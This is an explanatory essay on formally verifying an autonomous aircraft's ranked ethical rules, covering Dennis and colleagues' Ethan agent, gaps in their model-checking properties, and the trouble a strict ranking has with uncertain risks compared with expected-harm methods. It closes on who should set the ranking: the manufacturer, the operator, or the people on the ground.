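The gap is more serious in the low-fuel case, where the whole decision depends on a tie. Properties of the same form would also hold for an agent that landed in the field with power lines instead of on the empty road. The power-line landing violates four concerns, and the lists for all four include both infrastructure and people. The road violates the infrastructure concern and the other field violates the concern about people, so every property holds. At least one property would fail for an agent that chose the field with people,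 because landing on the road doesn't endanger people.

If every concern has its own rank, the properties together prove that the selected plan's worst concern is no more serious than that of any untried plan. This is the first step of the ranked rule and excludes the most alarming errors, but it doesn't cover what the agent does when plans' worst concerns are equal. Dennis and colleagues write that "further similar properties" can establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical option, but they don't print any.

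### Properties that compare whole labels

When two plans violate the same concern, the ranked rule ignores it and looks further down. The properties can do the same if each list leaves out any graver concern that the selected plan itself violates. In the low-fuel case, this means adding

□((B concern(infrastructure) ∧ B concern(objects)) → B others_violate([objects, people]))

An agent that chose the power lines would violate this property, because landing on the road endangers neither objects on the ground nor people. The equivalent property for the intruder has φ₃ and φ₄ in its condition and only φ₃ in its list. An early emergency landing would violate it, because returning to base endangers nothing on the ground.

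A complete set of these properties captures the ranked rule when no two concerns share a rank. Let S be the set of concerns that the selected plan violates and T the set that an untried plan violates. The untried plan is more ethical exactly when the most serious concern that only one of the plans violates is in S. This cannot happen if, for every concern in S, T contains either that concern or a more serious one that is not in S.

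The designers need one property for each combination of a concern with a set of graver concerns, or 2ⁿ − 1 properties for n concerns. Four concerns require 15 properties and five require 31. These properties are not enough if three or more concerns share a rank. A plan that violates two of them is worse than a plan that violates only a third, but others_violate cannot express how many concerns a plan violates.

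A simpler approach would use one rule that compares whole labels and one property stating that the agent never believes an untried plan is better than the selected one. But the rule would have to be written separately from Ethan's own comparison code. If both followed the definition printed in 2013, for example, both would repeat that definition's errors over concerns of equal rank, and the checker would not detect them.

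*Formal verification of moral values in MAS*, a study of multi-agent systems, describes how to derive a set of formal properties from an ethical rule that orders conflicting moral rules. An agent whose behaviour satisfies all the properties follows the ethical rule. Deriving the properties this way is safer than choosing them by hand, because the designers don't have to notice every kind of tie themselves.

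### What the 2016 article proved

The 2016 article by Dennis and colleagues extended the checks. In their 2018 survey, Dennis and Fisher summarise the main result as a proof that if the agent chose a plan that violated a principle, it did so only because all the other available options were worse. Read strictly, this summary leaves out ties, where another option is equally bad.

Dennis (2023), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, a set of slides that cites the article, lists three ways in which the researchers varied the situations that the agent faced:

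- They used plans without names and tried every combination of violated concerns, checking that the agent always selected the least unethical plan.
- They fixed the plans and their consequences but varied which plans were available.
- They fixed the plans and their consequences but varied whether the plans succeeded, as in the 2013 check of the intruder.

The most important improvement is trying every combination of concerns. This includes cases in which two plans tie on their gravest concern but differ on a less serious one, so a property that compared whole labels would cover the gap in the 2013 proof. The extra combinations would not help if the property still compared single concerns. The slides do not give the formula, so it is unclear which comparison was used.

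Checking all the combinations takes a lot of computation. With four concerns, a plan can have 16 different labels, so three plans can have 4,096 combinations of labels. With five concerns and four plans, there are more than a million, not counting the variation in which plans succeed. The number of combinations grows exponentially with both plans and concerns, though a model could be designed to skip some that differ only in the order of the plans.

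In 2013, Dennis and colleagues left open how the approach would scale. According to Nallur's *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), the 2016 article reported that verifying four properties took four days. If that was the total, each property took about a day, more than 3,000 times as long as in 2013. Nallur's account of the figure calls for some caution, because Nallur also writes that the method assumes only one plan could apply, when its purpose is to choose among several.

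A four-day check is practical if the designers run it once, before the aircraft flies. It is a problem if the policy changes during operation, and Nallur points out that model checkers cannot handle such changes in real time. Separating the model from the properties might save time, because the checker wouldn't have to rerun the agent program for every property. *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* (Dennis, 2024) includes tutorials on exporting models from AJPF to SPIN, the faster checker used in the 2011 study, and to PRISM, which calculates probabilities.

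### Four landing sites in every combination

In 2024, Dennis and Fisher described how the researchers had varied the available plans in the low-fuel case. The model checker tried any combination of four landing sites, the original three and the empty field. Leaving out the case with no site at all, there are 15 combinations, and the four general principles give these results:

| Sites within reach | Combinations | Where the aircraft should land |
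|---|---|---|
| Empty field, with or without others | 8 | Empty field |
| No empty field, but the road, the power-line field or both | 6 | Road or power-line field |
| Only the field with people | 1 | Field with people |

Dennis and Fisher checked, among other things, that the aircraft would land on the road only if the empty field was unavailable. They report that the principles and their order gave the behaviour they wanted.

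In two of the six combinations in the second row, both the road and the power-line field are available. The general principles rank the two sites equally, and the property about the empty field holds whichever one the agent picks. Designers who want the road, as in 2013, could add a property stating that the aircraft never lands among power lines when it can reach the road. If the program chose the power-line field, the checker would report the landing, showing the designers that their principles are too coarse to distinguish the two sites.

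In her slides, Dennis describes the check as confirming that the aircraft landed on a road only "if no field were available to land in". Taken literally, that requirement would allow the aircraft to land in a field with people in it and forbid it to land on an empty road instead. Dennis means a safe field, as the 2024 version makes clear, but a programmer translating a requirement into logic has to spell out such details.

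Readers can rerun the check with the code for the low-fuel example, which comes with MCAPL, the free software framework that contains AJPF. However, the 2024 manual does not document the ethical aircraft programs, and the framework needs Java 8 because the packaged version of Java PathFinder, on which AJPF is built, does not work with later versions of Java.

### Obeying the wrong policy

Verification checks whether a system meets its stated requirements, and validation checks whether those requirements are the right ones. Dennis and Fisher divide their ethical properties similarly. The proof that the agent always picks the least unethical plan is verification. The four-site check is closer to validation, because the researchers decided beforehand where it would be sensible for the aircraft to land and then tested whether the policy made it land there.

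Another example of verification comes from a project in which a robot had to keep a person away from danger. The robot's ethical governor compared possible tasks using Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival third. For each pair of tasks and each law, the model checker tried all three possibilities: one task was better, the other was better, or they were equal. With two or three tasks available, the governor selected a task that violated the third law only if every alternative violated the first or the second.

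The researchers say that this result does not show whether the laws match anyone's values. They used Asimov's laws as a test code despite "their obvious shortcomings", and the proof would have been just as sound for a worse code.

The printed program for the brake failure is more troubling because the designers did not intend the bad policy. Its ranks are reversed, so turning left has the list [4, 3], turning right has [4, 2] and carrying straight on has [1], and the agent carries straight on. If it couldn't, it would turn right, towards the airport worker, and it would turn left only as a last resort, which is the exact reverse of the intended order.

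A proof that this agent obeys its policy would succeed. The program ranks hitting the manned aircraft as the least serious of the four concerns, so the matching property requires only that every other plan violate at least one of the four. Turning left and turning right both do. Properties that compared whole labels would also hold, since the agent picks the plan that its policy ranks best.

The checker would report the fault if someone wrote the properties from the ranks in the text. Those properties would require an agent that carried straight on to believe that every other plan also risked hitting the manned aircraft, but turning left doesn't. The designers should therefore write the properties from the original requirements, not from the program's list. The 2013 properties for the intruder contain their own hand-written lists, which would have exposed some slips of this kind, but the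 paper reports no checks on the brake-failure program.

### The house that would not evacuate

A mistake in an ethical model can be much harder to spot than a reversed list. Dennis and Fisher describe one that they met while developing Juno, a system that lets an agent reason with different ethical theories. In this case, the agent ran a smart home and used the principle of double effect, a doctrine with roots in Catholic theology about actions that have both good and bad consequences. Under their version, an action is permissible only if it meets five conditions:

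1. The action itself is not bad.
2. No bad consequence is intended.
3. Some good consequence is intended.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
5. The good consequences outweigh the bad ones overall.

The house is on fire at night. The agent can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. If the lights are on, people can see. If they can see and the agent attempts an evacuation, they leave, which makes them safe. The designers valued people's safety at 10 and having the lights on at −1, because the lights use electricity. They expected the agent to turn on the lights and evacuate the house, for a total of 9.

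The agent refused. Having the lights on counts as a bad consequence, and it is also a means to people's safety, because nobody could see the way out without them. The fourth condition forbids using a bad consequence as a means, no matter how good the result, so a small electricity cost blocked the rescue.

Dennis and Fisher admit that they had not fully understood the principle's conditions. They argue that many other people would also have missed the problem, even with the model translated into plain language, because every line looks reasonable. This is their main reason for doubting that stakeholder approval makes verification unnecessary. The researchers who built Juno could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate, later consequence of the lights being on. It would then be a side effect of the rescue instead of a step towards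 it.

Moving the electricity cost would not be enough to repair the simplified model in the paper, because the model also fails the third condition. The only intended consequence it lists for the evacuation is that people leave the house, which has no positive value in itself. The house would still not evacuate people until somebody added their safety to the list of intended consequences.

The useful property to check here is one that doesn't mention the ethical principle. Dennis and Fisher tried to verify that the house always evacuates in a fire, day or night, whatever else is true. Checking only that the agent applied double effect correctly would not have caught the model that left people in the fire. Verifying the aircraft requires similar properties, such as that it never heads for a manned aircraft while there is another way off the runway.

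These checks might also be useful after the system is in service. Dennis and Fisher suggest that an agent that learns its users' values could retest itself on standard scenarios and flag any preferences that conflict with ordinary ethics. An aircraft given a list of concerns for an unfamiliar place could do the same before relying on the list. Checking fifteen combinations of landing sites would take far less time than checking every possible set of labels.

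### Looking for faults in the rules themselves

A scenario reveals a fault only if somebody thinks of the right scenario. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, look for structural errors in a set of ethical rules without relying on particular cases. Their rules have an if-then form and are fuzzy, meaning that a condition such as "the risk is high" can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. They convert the rules into a Petri net, a graph in which tokens pass from the conditions of a rule to its conclusions. They then map every state that the net can reach and use the map to find four kinds of error:

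- Incompleteness, where a condition never matches the conclusion of any other rule, or a conclusion leads nowhere.
- Inconsistency, where the rules lead to both a statement and its opposite.
- Circularity, where a chain of rules returns to its starting point and could loop forever.
- Redundancy, where a rule repeats or duplicates part of another.

The approach is illustrated with a medical case. For an aircraft's ranked list, some of these checks are unnecessary, because a ranking numbered 1 to 5 cannot be circular. A check for incompleteness would be more useful. It could detect a label that mentions a concern the policy doesn't rank, or a ranked concern that no label mentions.

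It would still miss the errors described above. The reversed brake-failure list is complete and consistent. The intruder list omits people on the ground, but the planner's labels omit them too, so nothing is left unmatched. Structural checks can find rules that don't fit together, but somebody has to compare the rules with the real world to find out whether they are right.

In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, Ghosh and Smith (2025) construct the model automatically from obligatory, permissible and forbidden actions, then check it with queries in temporal logic. This could reduce the effort of preparing a system for certification. The three categories of action do not determine the choice of site in the forced landing, though, because a designer who forbids all three sites still needs a way to rank them.

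Limarga, Song and colleagues express several principles from moral philosophy in the situation calculus, a logic for describing how actions change the world, to verify whether a plan is ethically permissible. They also propose general properties that such principles should have. If researchers could agree on such properties, designers could test an ethical theory before building it into a machine. They might then have noticed that double effect can forbid a rescue because of a trivial harm.

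### What the proof leaves out

All of the aircraft properties take the planner's proposals and labels as given. The 2013 proof also relies on Ethan storing its extra beliefs correctly. If a programming error prevented the agent from storing concern(φ₄) when it selected a plan that risked hitting an aircraft, the condition of the φ₄ property would never be met, so the property would hold however bad the choice was. If the agent instead failed to store the label of an untried plan, that plan would appear to violate nothing, and the checker would report a fault that did not exist. The programmers would lose some time on the false alarm, but the missing concern would go unnoticed.

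An easy safeguard is to give the checker a property that ought to fail. For the intruder, the designers could state that the agent never believes concern(φ₄). A correct agent comes to believe concern(φ₄) when the left turn fails and it returns to base, so the checker should produce that run as a counterexample. If the property holds instead, the φ₄ check has not tested anything. The same technique would have shown that the φ₃ property holds only when the agent has run out of plans.

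Proving anything about the world outside the agent requires explicit assumptions. Dennis's slides describe an example from work with Fisher and Alan Winfield, in which a robot tries to stop a person from falling into a hole. If the robot can always find a safe path to the person when it believes the person is in danger, the person doesn't fall in. The researchers also used PRISM to calculate how likely the person was to fall.

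A comparable statement for the aircraft would be that it never lands among people while it can reach another site, provided that the planner proposes every reachable site and labels each one correctly. The model checker can prove the agent's part of this statement. This fits Dennis and Fisher's 2018 proposal to verify the ethical reasoning separately from the accuracy of the evidence. Their book *Verifiable Autonomous Systems* also has a chapter on monitoring a running system to recognise when the abstractions behind a proof no longer hold. The assumption about the planner needs separate evidence, such as the simulated landings that Ortiz and colleagues ran.

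## What a strict order assumes about harm

Even a correct label on a landing site records only that a plan risks violating a concern. Dennis and colleagues (2013) don't specify how large the risk must be for the label to apply. The agent therefore has no information about how badly a landing might hurt someone, how likely that is or how many people are in the way. In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) point out that the 2013 framework doesn't deal with the likelihood of outcomes.

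### One person or a hundred

Suppose an aircraft low on fuel can reach only two fields. One person is walking a dog in the first, and a hundred people are watching a cricket match in the second. Under the low-fuel list, both landings have the ranks [5, 2], with 5 for the people and 2 for the 500-foot rule, so the agent may choose either. Even if it landed on the cricket match, a model checker would confirm that it had picked a least unethical plan.

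The result is worse if the dog walker's field also contains a shed that the aircraft might hit. That field's list becomes [5, 3, 2], and the agent now favors landing among the hundred, because it treats the danger to people as equal in both fields and landing there avoids the shed.

Designers could repair this by changing the labels. If the planner entered the concern once for each person the aircraft would probably hit, the crowded field would have several entries of rank 5 and the other field at most one. The existing comparison rule already counts violations at each rank, so it would choose the dog walker's field. But the planner would have to estimate how many people the aircraft would hit, which is harder than counting the people present. A small drone that falls into a crowd may hit only one person.

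Counting the people harmed doesn't account for how badly each is harmed. A rank 5 entry covers both a bruise and a death, so the agent would kill one person to avoid bruising two. The designers could rank "kill a person" above "injure a person", but then the agent would let any number of people lose a leg to prevent one death.

*Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives*, a 2023 article, describes a case in which all these quantities matter. A drone is flying over a football stadium during a match with a few seconds of battery left. It can crash into the stadium and hit spectators or players, or climb above 500 feet and collide with a small passenger aircraft. Both options breach "do not harm people", so that principle doesn't determine which to choose. The line-up list ranks manned aircraft above people on foot, so a drone following it would crash into the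 crowd. This might be the right choice, since a collision in the air could kill everyone on board, but it depends on the drone's weight, the number of seats in the aircraft and the chance of hitting it at all.

### A one-in-a-million risk

Ethan's order gives graver concerns lexical priority, which means that no amount of a lesser harm can outweigh any amount of a graver one. The idea is appealing when the outcomes are certain. Hardly anyone would run a person over to save a thousand runway lights, or even a million. Kolker and colleagues take another example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who compares an apple with a holiday in Hawaii. Even 1,000 apples, or 1,001, aren't necessarily a better deal than the holiday.

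Lexical priority works less well when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the aircraft can land in only two places. Landing in a field would certainly bring down a power line that serves a hospital, and landing in a meadow would carry a one-in-a-million chance of hitting somebody hidden in the long grass. If the planner labels every risk, however small, the meadow has the list [5, 2] and the field has [4, 3, 2, 1]. Because 5 outranks 4, the agent chooses the field and brings down the line.

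Suppose the hospital's backup generators fail one time in a thousand, and a failure would kill one patient on a ventilator. Bringing down the line then causes 0.001 deaths on average, while landing in the meadow causes at most 0.000001. Under a policy that puts people first, the agent has chosen the plan that is at least a thousand times as likely to kill someone.

Cutting off a hospital's power also endangers people, so one could object that the planner mislabelled the field. With that concern added, the field's list is [5, 4, 3, 2, 1], and the agent correctly lands in the meadow, but only because the field has more violations at the lower ranks. If the meadow were a playground where the aircraft had an even chance of hitting a child, the lists would not change and the agent would land on the playground.

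Absolute moral rules face the same problem. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, describe a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, and nobody knows whether the skier means to kill them or is innocent. A rule against intentionally killing an innocent person doesn't settle whether to shoot someone who may be innocent.

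In 2010, the philosopher Michael Huemer extended the criticism to any theory that gives some reasons infinitely more weight than others. If such a theory counts only violations that are certain to occur, it becomes irrelevant, because almost nothing is certain. If it counts every possible violation, it makes absurd demands. If it counts only violations above some level of probability, it can permit each of two actions while forbidding someone to do both.

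An aircraft's planner faces the same options. As the low-fuel example showed, a planner that counts every possible collision as harm can't use the top-ranked principle to choose between sites, and one that counts only near-certain collisions can overlook the risk to a crowd.

The agent could instead compare probabilities. It would first minimise the chance of hitting a person and consider property only when two sites were equally safe for people. This would distinguish the playground from the meadow, but two sites almost never carry exactly the same risk, so the agent would hardly ever consider property. For example, it would bring down the hospital's power line to reduce the risk to a person from 1.1 in a million to 1 in a million.

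Ignoring small differences doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the agent treats two risks as equal if they differ by less than 1 in 10,000, and has these sites to choose from:

| Site | Chance of hitting a person | Property damage |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | Severe |
| B | 0.8 in 10,000 | Moderate |
| C | 1.6 in 10,000 | Slight |

Site B ranks above A because their risks count as equal and B involves less damage. C ranks above B for the same reason. But A ranks above C because its risk is lower by enough to count. Every site ranks below another, so the agent no longer has a least unethical plan. Sorting risks into fixed bands prevents this cycle but still requires thresholds between the bands.

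### What a threshold decides

Suppose the planner adds "collide with people" only when the chance is at least 1 in 10,000. The meadow's list is then [2], the agent lands there, and the hospital keeps its power. By setting that threshold, the designers have decided how much risk to a person they will accept to save property, a trade the strict order was supposed to rule out.

Under the threshold, the trade also doesn't depend on what the property is worth. The table below uses invented prices and assumes that hitting a person kills them. Dividing the value of the property by the chance of a death gives the value of a life at which the two options would have the same expected loss.

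| Labelling rule | Chance of killing a person | Property at stake | What the agent does | Implied value of a life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any risk | 1 in 1,000,000 | Power line, £200,000 | Destroys the line | Over £200 billion |
| Threshold of 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 8,000 | Power line, £200,000 | Destroys the line | Over £1.6 billion |
| Threshold of 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 12,500 | Runway light, £80 | Risks the person | Under £1 million |

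The last two rows come from the same policy. A risk to a person just above the threshold outweighs any amount of property, while one just below it doesn't outweigh even a light. Designers could fix this by raising the threshold when more is at stake. Kolker and colleagues find this tempting for absolute rules in general, but warn that it could soon turn into an elaborate form of utilitarianism, which absolute rules are meant to avoid.

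Thresholds also have trouble with sequences of actions. Smith and Jackson add a second skier, who threatens another group of people. The chance that each skier is innocent may be low enough to permit shooting that skier, but the chance that at least one is innocent is higher and may exceed the limit. The rule then permits each shot on its own but forbids taking both.

The same thing can happen when an aircraft tries one manoeuvre after another. If a left turn and a return to base each carry a 0.6 in 10,000 chance of killing someone, neither reaches the threshold. If the planner proposed both as a single route, it would calculate a risk of about 1.2 in 10,000 and add the label. The agent's choice could therefore depend on whether the planner proposes the manoeuvres together or separately.

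Defenders of absolute rules can reply that such rules protect each person separately. Each skier's innocence is then a separate question, so there is no reason to add the risks together. This reply is plausible for the skiers but not for a drone over a stadium. If the drone is certain to hit one of 20,000 spectators, and each is equally likely to be hit, each person's risk is 1 in 20,000. That is half the threshold, so a rule about individual risk would leave the plan unlabelled even though the drone is certain to hit someone.

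Alternatively, the threshold could apply to the combined risk from everything an operator does. If a fleet makes 10,000 emergency landings, each with a risk of hitting someone just below 1 in 10,000, it will hit about one person on average. An operator that considers this too many can set a lower threshold for each landing, but it has to predict how many emergencies its aircraft will have. A landing that is acceptable for a small fleet may also become unacceptable when the fleet grows.

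An engineer's most convincing reply is that the risks in most emergencies aren't this close. In the original low-fuel case, the aircraft detects people in one field and none on the road, so the risks probably differ by a factor of hundreds. Any threshold between them leads to the same choice of site. But this is only reassuring when the risks differ that much, and the difference can shrink if traffic moves onto the road before the aircraft lands.

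### Expected deaths

The main alternative to a ranking is to estimate how much harm each plan would do on average. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Biparty Multiobjective UAV Path Planning*, calculate the danger to pedestrians at each point on a drone's route as

expected deaths = P × S × σ × R

P is the probability that the drone crashes, which depends on the reliability of its hardware and software. S is the area that the crash affects, σ is the number of people per unit area, and R is the probability that a person in the affected area dies. R depends on the impact energy and how much shelter people have. Chen and colleagues calculate a similar figure for people in vehicles, using traffic density, and add up both figures along the route.

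In a forced landing, the aircraft is certain to come down, so P is 1. Suppose that the dog walker's field and the cricket field each cover 10,000 square metres, that the landing affects 50 square metres and that half of the people it hits die. The expected deaths are

- 1 × 50 × 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.0025 for the field with one person
- 1 × 50 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the field with a hundred people

The second landing is a hundred times as dangerous, and a shed in the first field wouldn't change that. The calculation assumes the aircraft is equally likely to land on any part of the field. An aircraft that can still steer could avoid one person much more easily than a crowd, so the real difference is probably larger.

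Minimising expected harm also gives sensible results in the hospital case. The aircraft would land in the meadow if the risk there were one in a million, but would bring down the power line if the alternative were a playground with an even chance of hitting a child. Under a ranking that counts any risk, it would bring down the line both times. A ranking that counts only risks above 1 in 10,000 leads to the same two choices as expected harm, because one risk is far below the threshold and the other is far above it.

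Chen and colleagues treat property as a separate objective, with a score based on the drone's altitude. The score is constant up to the city's median building height and falls above it. It doesn't reflect what a building is worth or used for, so a hospital counts the same as a warehouse. It also can't be added to the expected deaths, because the two have different units.

Their planner has an efficiency department, concerned with matters such as path length and energy use, and a safety department, concerned with deaths, property and noise. It looks for routes that are Pareto optimal for both departments. A route is Pareto optimal for a department if no other route is better on one of its objectives and at least as good on the rest. The article illustrates this with five routes scored on four objectives, where lower scores are better. I have assumed that the scores follow the order in which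 the article names the objectives:

| Route | Job quality | Time | Fatality risk | Noise | Optimal for both departments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| X2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| X3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | No |
| X4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | No |
| X5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | No |

X4 has the lowest risk of killing someone, but the method eliminates it because X2 is better on both efficiency objectives. Keeping the objectives separate therefore avoids putting a price on life, but it gives life no priority over a quick delivery. Two routes remain, and choosing between them means trading fatality risk against noise. A company can discuss that choice when it plans the next day's deliveries, but an aircraft running out of fuel has to make it alone.

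To choose automatically, the aircraft needs an exchange rate. If L is the value that the designers give to a life, the total cost of a plan is

expected deaths × L + expected property damage

With a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone in the meadow and a £200,000 power line, the meadow is better unless L, the value placed on a life, exceeds £200 billion, so people don't have to agree on the exact figure. But if the risk is 1 in 100, the threshold falls to £20 million. An aircraft set to value a life at £2 million would then choose the meadow, while one set to £50 million would bring down the line. Many people would object to a 1% chance of killing someone to save a power line, even if the calculation favoured it.

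The method also needs good probabilities, but population density doesn't show who is in a field today, and the area of a crash depends on the angle and speed of the landing. Even with perfect numbers, a total leaves out how the harm comes about. Dennis and Fisher describe the philosopher Philippa Foot's examples in which one death saves five people. The death comes from diverting a runaway trolley towards one person, pushing someone into its path, or killing a person for their organs. The totals are the same, but people judge the cases very differently. Ethan's ranking doesn't distinguish them either, which is a reason for caution about both methods.

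### The case for a ranking

In their 2018 survey, Dennis and Fisher argue against multi-objective optimisation, the family of techniques that Chen and colleagues use. They find it tempting but think it makes a system's decisions harder to understand and verify. They also doubt that a function can easily capture human well-being, so they prefer explicit rules about its components, such as safety and privacy.

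A ranking is easy for the public to dispute. Someone who lives near an airfield can read that hitting people is worse than damaging infrastructure, which is worse than hitting objects on the ground, and disagree with any part of that order. A monetary value on life is just as easy to read, but its consequences are harder to predict because they depend on the aircraft's estimates of population density, impact area and lethality during the emergency.

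Labels are also easier to check afterwards than probabilities. If an aircraft lands in a field its planner labelled empty, an investigator can find out whether there were people in it. If the planner put the chance of hitting someone at 1 in 10,000, a single landing can't show whether the estimate was right, even if the aircraft hit someone. Testing the estimate would take many similar landings, and emergencies are rare.

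Nallur identifies another weakness of numerical methods in a robot whose designers encoded Asimov's laws as negative utilities, with the largest penalty for breaking the first law. A small change to the code, even a typing error, could reverse the robot's priorities. Such errors can also occur in Ethan, where the printed program for the brake failure has its ranks reversed. But a reader can spot a reversed list of four lines much more easily than a wrong weight in a long formula.

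Rankings also suit model checking because the number of possible labels is limited. Five concerns give 32 possible labels, and a checker can try them all. Probabilities and numbers of people have no such limit unless the designers group them into bands. A checker could still prove that an agent always picks the lowest total, but this would only show that the agent adds and compares numbers correctly. Most of the ethical difficulty would be in setting those numbers, which the proof would not cover.

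This defence is strong when the risks are large and obviously different, as in the published scenarios, but weaker when they are small, because the ranking then depends on a threshold that doesn't appear in the policy. Someone who read only the list would not know whether the aircraft ignores risks below 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, although this could determine where it lands.

### Methods in between

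Some systems record degrees of harm without adding everything up. Alan Winfield's robots combine the scores of their simulated actions in a weighted sum. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) aimed to verify this kind of system. According to the 2018 survey, it converted the scores into logical comparisons of how severe an outcome is and whether a human or a robot suffers it. Harm to humans takes priority, and severity ranks the outcomes within each group. An aircraft that used this approach could tell a bruise from a death, but it would still need a way to account for probability.

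GenEth, a system by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, learns trade-offs from professional ethicists' judgements. It scores two options on features such as privacy and harm to a patient, then calculates the difference on each. A learned principle divides the possible differences into regions and specifies which option to prefer in each region. For example, a principle might accept a large loss of privacy to avoid a small loss of safety. GenEth can therefore account for the size of a difference without a single exchange rate between features, and it can cite the relevant region to justify a choice. But even a fairly simple case study needed 13 regions, and Dennis and Fisher see such complexity as a reason to verify the rules.

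Kolker and colleagues use a procedure that Hansson developed, called hypothetical retrospection. The agent imagines that each possible outcome of each action has already happened, then considers whether it could defend its decision. It compares the outcome with every outcome of the other actions, using two questions:

1. Did this outcome breach a principle that the other outcome did not?
2. Was the chosen action more likely to breach that principle than the other action?

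If the answer to both questions is yes, the agent can't defend the outcome. It selects an action whose outcomes are all defensible or, if there isn't one, the action with the highest total probability of defensible outcomes.

With the earlier figures, the aircraft has about a 0.5% chance of hitting the dog walker if it lands in that field, and a 40% chance of hitting at least one person if it lands at the cricket match. If it hits the dog walker, a critic could point out that it might have hit nobody at the match, but the agent can reply that the match was much riskier. If it hits a spectator, the agent can't give that reply. Landing in the dog walker's field is therefore defensible whatever happens, while landing at the match is defensible only if nobody is hit, which has about a 60% chance.

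Kolker and colleagues tested the procedure on an autonomous library. A student is revising the night before a test, and other students' records show which book would help. In the example, recommending the book raises the student's chance of passing from 30% to 54%, but there is a 5% chance that the other students discover that their data was used. If a pass has a value of 1 and discovery a value of −1, the expected value is 0.49 for recommending the book and 0.30 for not recommending it, so the library recommends it. If discovery has a value of −5, the expected value of recommending the book falls to 0.29, and the library does not recommend it.

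The choice changes when the cost of discovery passes 4.8, and it is hard to justify a cost of 4.7 rather than 4.9. Kolker and colleagues therefore allow designers to sort values into classes, where anything in a higher class matters immeasurably more than anything in a lower one. This brings back lexical priority and its problem with small risks because, as they acknowledge, a higher class takes priority "no matter how remote" the probability.

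In the hospital example, suppose hitting a person is in the higher class and destroying the power line is in the lower one. The agent can always defend destroying the line by pointing to the one-in-a-million risk of hitting someone in the meadow. It can defend landing in the meadow 99.9999% of the time, but not if it hits someone. It therefore destroys the line.

Kolker and colleagues also let designers declare some outcomes forbidden. If hitting a person is forbidden and destroying the line is an ordinary loss, the agent chooses the meadow. But it would also choose a playground where it had a 99% chance of hitting a child. In the published algorithm, only a comparison of expected values can justify a loss of value, so the danger to the child can't justify destroying the line. The written explanation of the method also allows a justification based on another principle, so this may be a correctable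 fault in the algorithm.

The procedure accepts probabilities in words as well as numbers, using a scale that the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent devised. "Almost certainly not", the lowest category above impossibility, means 7%, give or take 5%. This would help a planner that can't produce exact figures, but the scale is too coarse for small risks, such as a chance of one in a million. The implementation also takes the possible outcomes as given, so an aircraft would still need a planner to work them out.

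A simpler compromise would keep Ethan's ranking and divide the concern about people by likelihood. The low-fuel list could become:

| Rank | Concern |
|---|---|
| 7 | Hit people, chance above 1 in 10 |
| 6 | Hit people, chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 |
| 5 | Damage critical infrastructure |
| 4 | Hit people, chance from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | Hit objects on the ground |
| 2 | Break the 500-foot rule |
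| 1 | Damage own aircraft |

The meadow now has the list [4, 2] and the power-line field [5, 3, 2, 1], so the agent lands in the meadow. It would still sacrifice a runway light to avoid a 1 in 12,500 chance of killing someone, because the light has rank 3. A plan can have at most one of the three entries about people, so there are 64 possible labels instead of 32. With three plans, the checker has eight times as many combinations to try.

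The bands still have sharp cutoffs, so a risk of 1 in 8,000 outweighs the hospital's power line and a risk of 1 in 12,500 doesn't. Designers could add bands for the number of people and the severity of their injuries, perhaps using regulators' existing categories of harm, but each addition makes the list harder to read. The advantage is that someone now has to state in the policy that a small risk to a person ranks below a hospital's electricity supply, and people who live under the flight path can disagree.

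## Who sets the ranking

Dennis and three colleagues proposed the ranking in their 2013 paper themselves, and offered the principles only as examples. The retired Royal Air Force navigator and the private pilot helped them find realistic emergencies. Nothing in the paper suggests that either of them, a regulator, an operator or anyone living near an airfield chose the ranks.

The choice of ranking hardly mattered for a prototype, because any order would have tested the software equally well. It matters for a working aircraft because people choose the concerns and their ranks, and the agent, which chooses only its actions, can't improve a bad order. Dennis and Fisher distinguish explicitly ethical systems, which consider right and wrong when they decide, from full moral agents, which can also choose their own standards of right and wrong. An aircraft running Ethan is only explicitly ethical,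 so its "developer or deployer" has to ensure that its reasoning is sound. Most aircraft have both a manufacturer and an operator, and neither has quite the same interests as the people on the ground.

### The candidates

The manufacturer has the strongest practical claim to set the ranking. It writes the agent, knows which outcomes the sensors can recognise, and has to produce the evidence for certification. If it sets one policy for every aircraft of a type, it has to verify only that policy. Engineers at Wisk Aero, a Californian company developing pilotless air taxis, already do something like this, setting priorities even if they never write a ranked list. Jonathan Lovegren, the company's head of autonomy, told the aviation magazine FLYING that his engineers put a large effort into determining how the aircraft should respond to events, and that they use the US Federal Aviation Administration's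 (FAA's) training standards for pilots as a guide.

A manufacturer may prefer a ranking that protects the aircraft, because it sells to operators who want their aircraft to survive. It may also prefer the ranking that is easiest to defend in court. The manufacturer might look less culpable if an aircraft carried straight on into a crowd than if the aircraft turned towards a single person, even though turning would do less harm.

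An operator knows the cargo, the route and the ground below, but it also owns the aircraft, which gives it the most obvious conflict of interest. Under the general order of 2013, for example, an aircraft would land on a road and do £80,000 of damage rather than land in a rough field and cost its operator £50,000 in repairs.

Liability law removes some of this temptation. In Britain, the Civil Aviation Act 1982 makes an aircraft's owner liable for damage on the ground without proof of negligence, so the owner in this example would do better to choose the field. Insurance can bring the temptation back if it covers damage to third parties but not to the aircraft, because the road is then the cheaper choice for the owner again.

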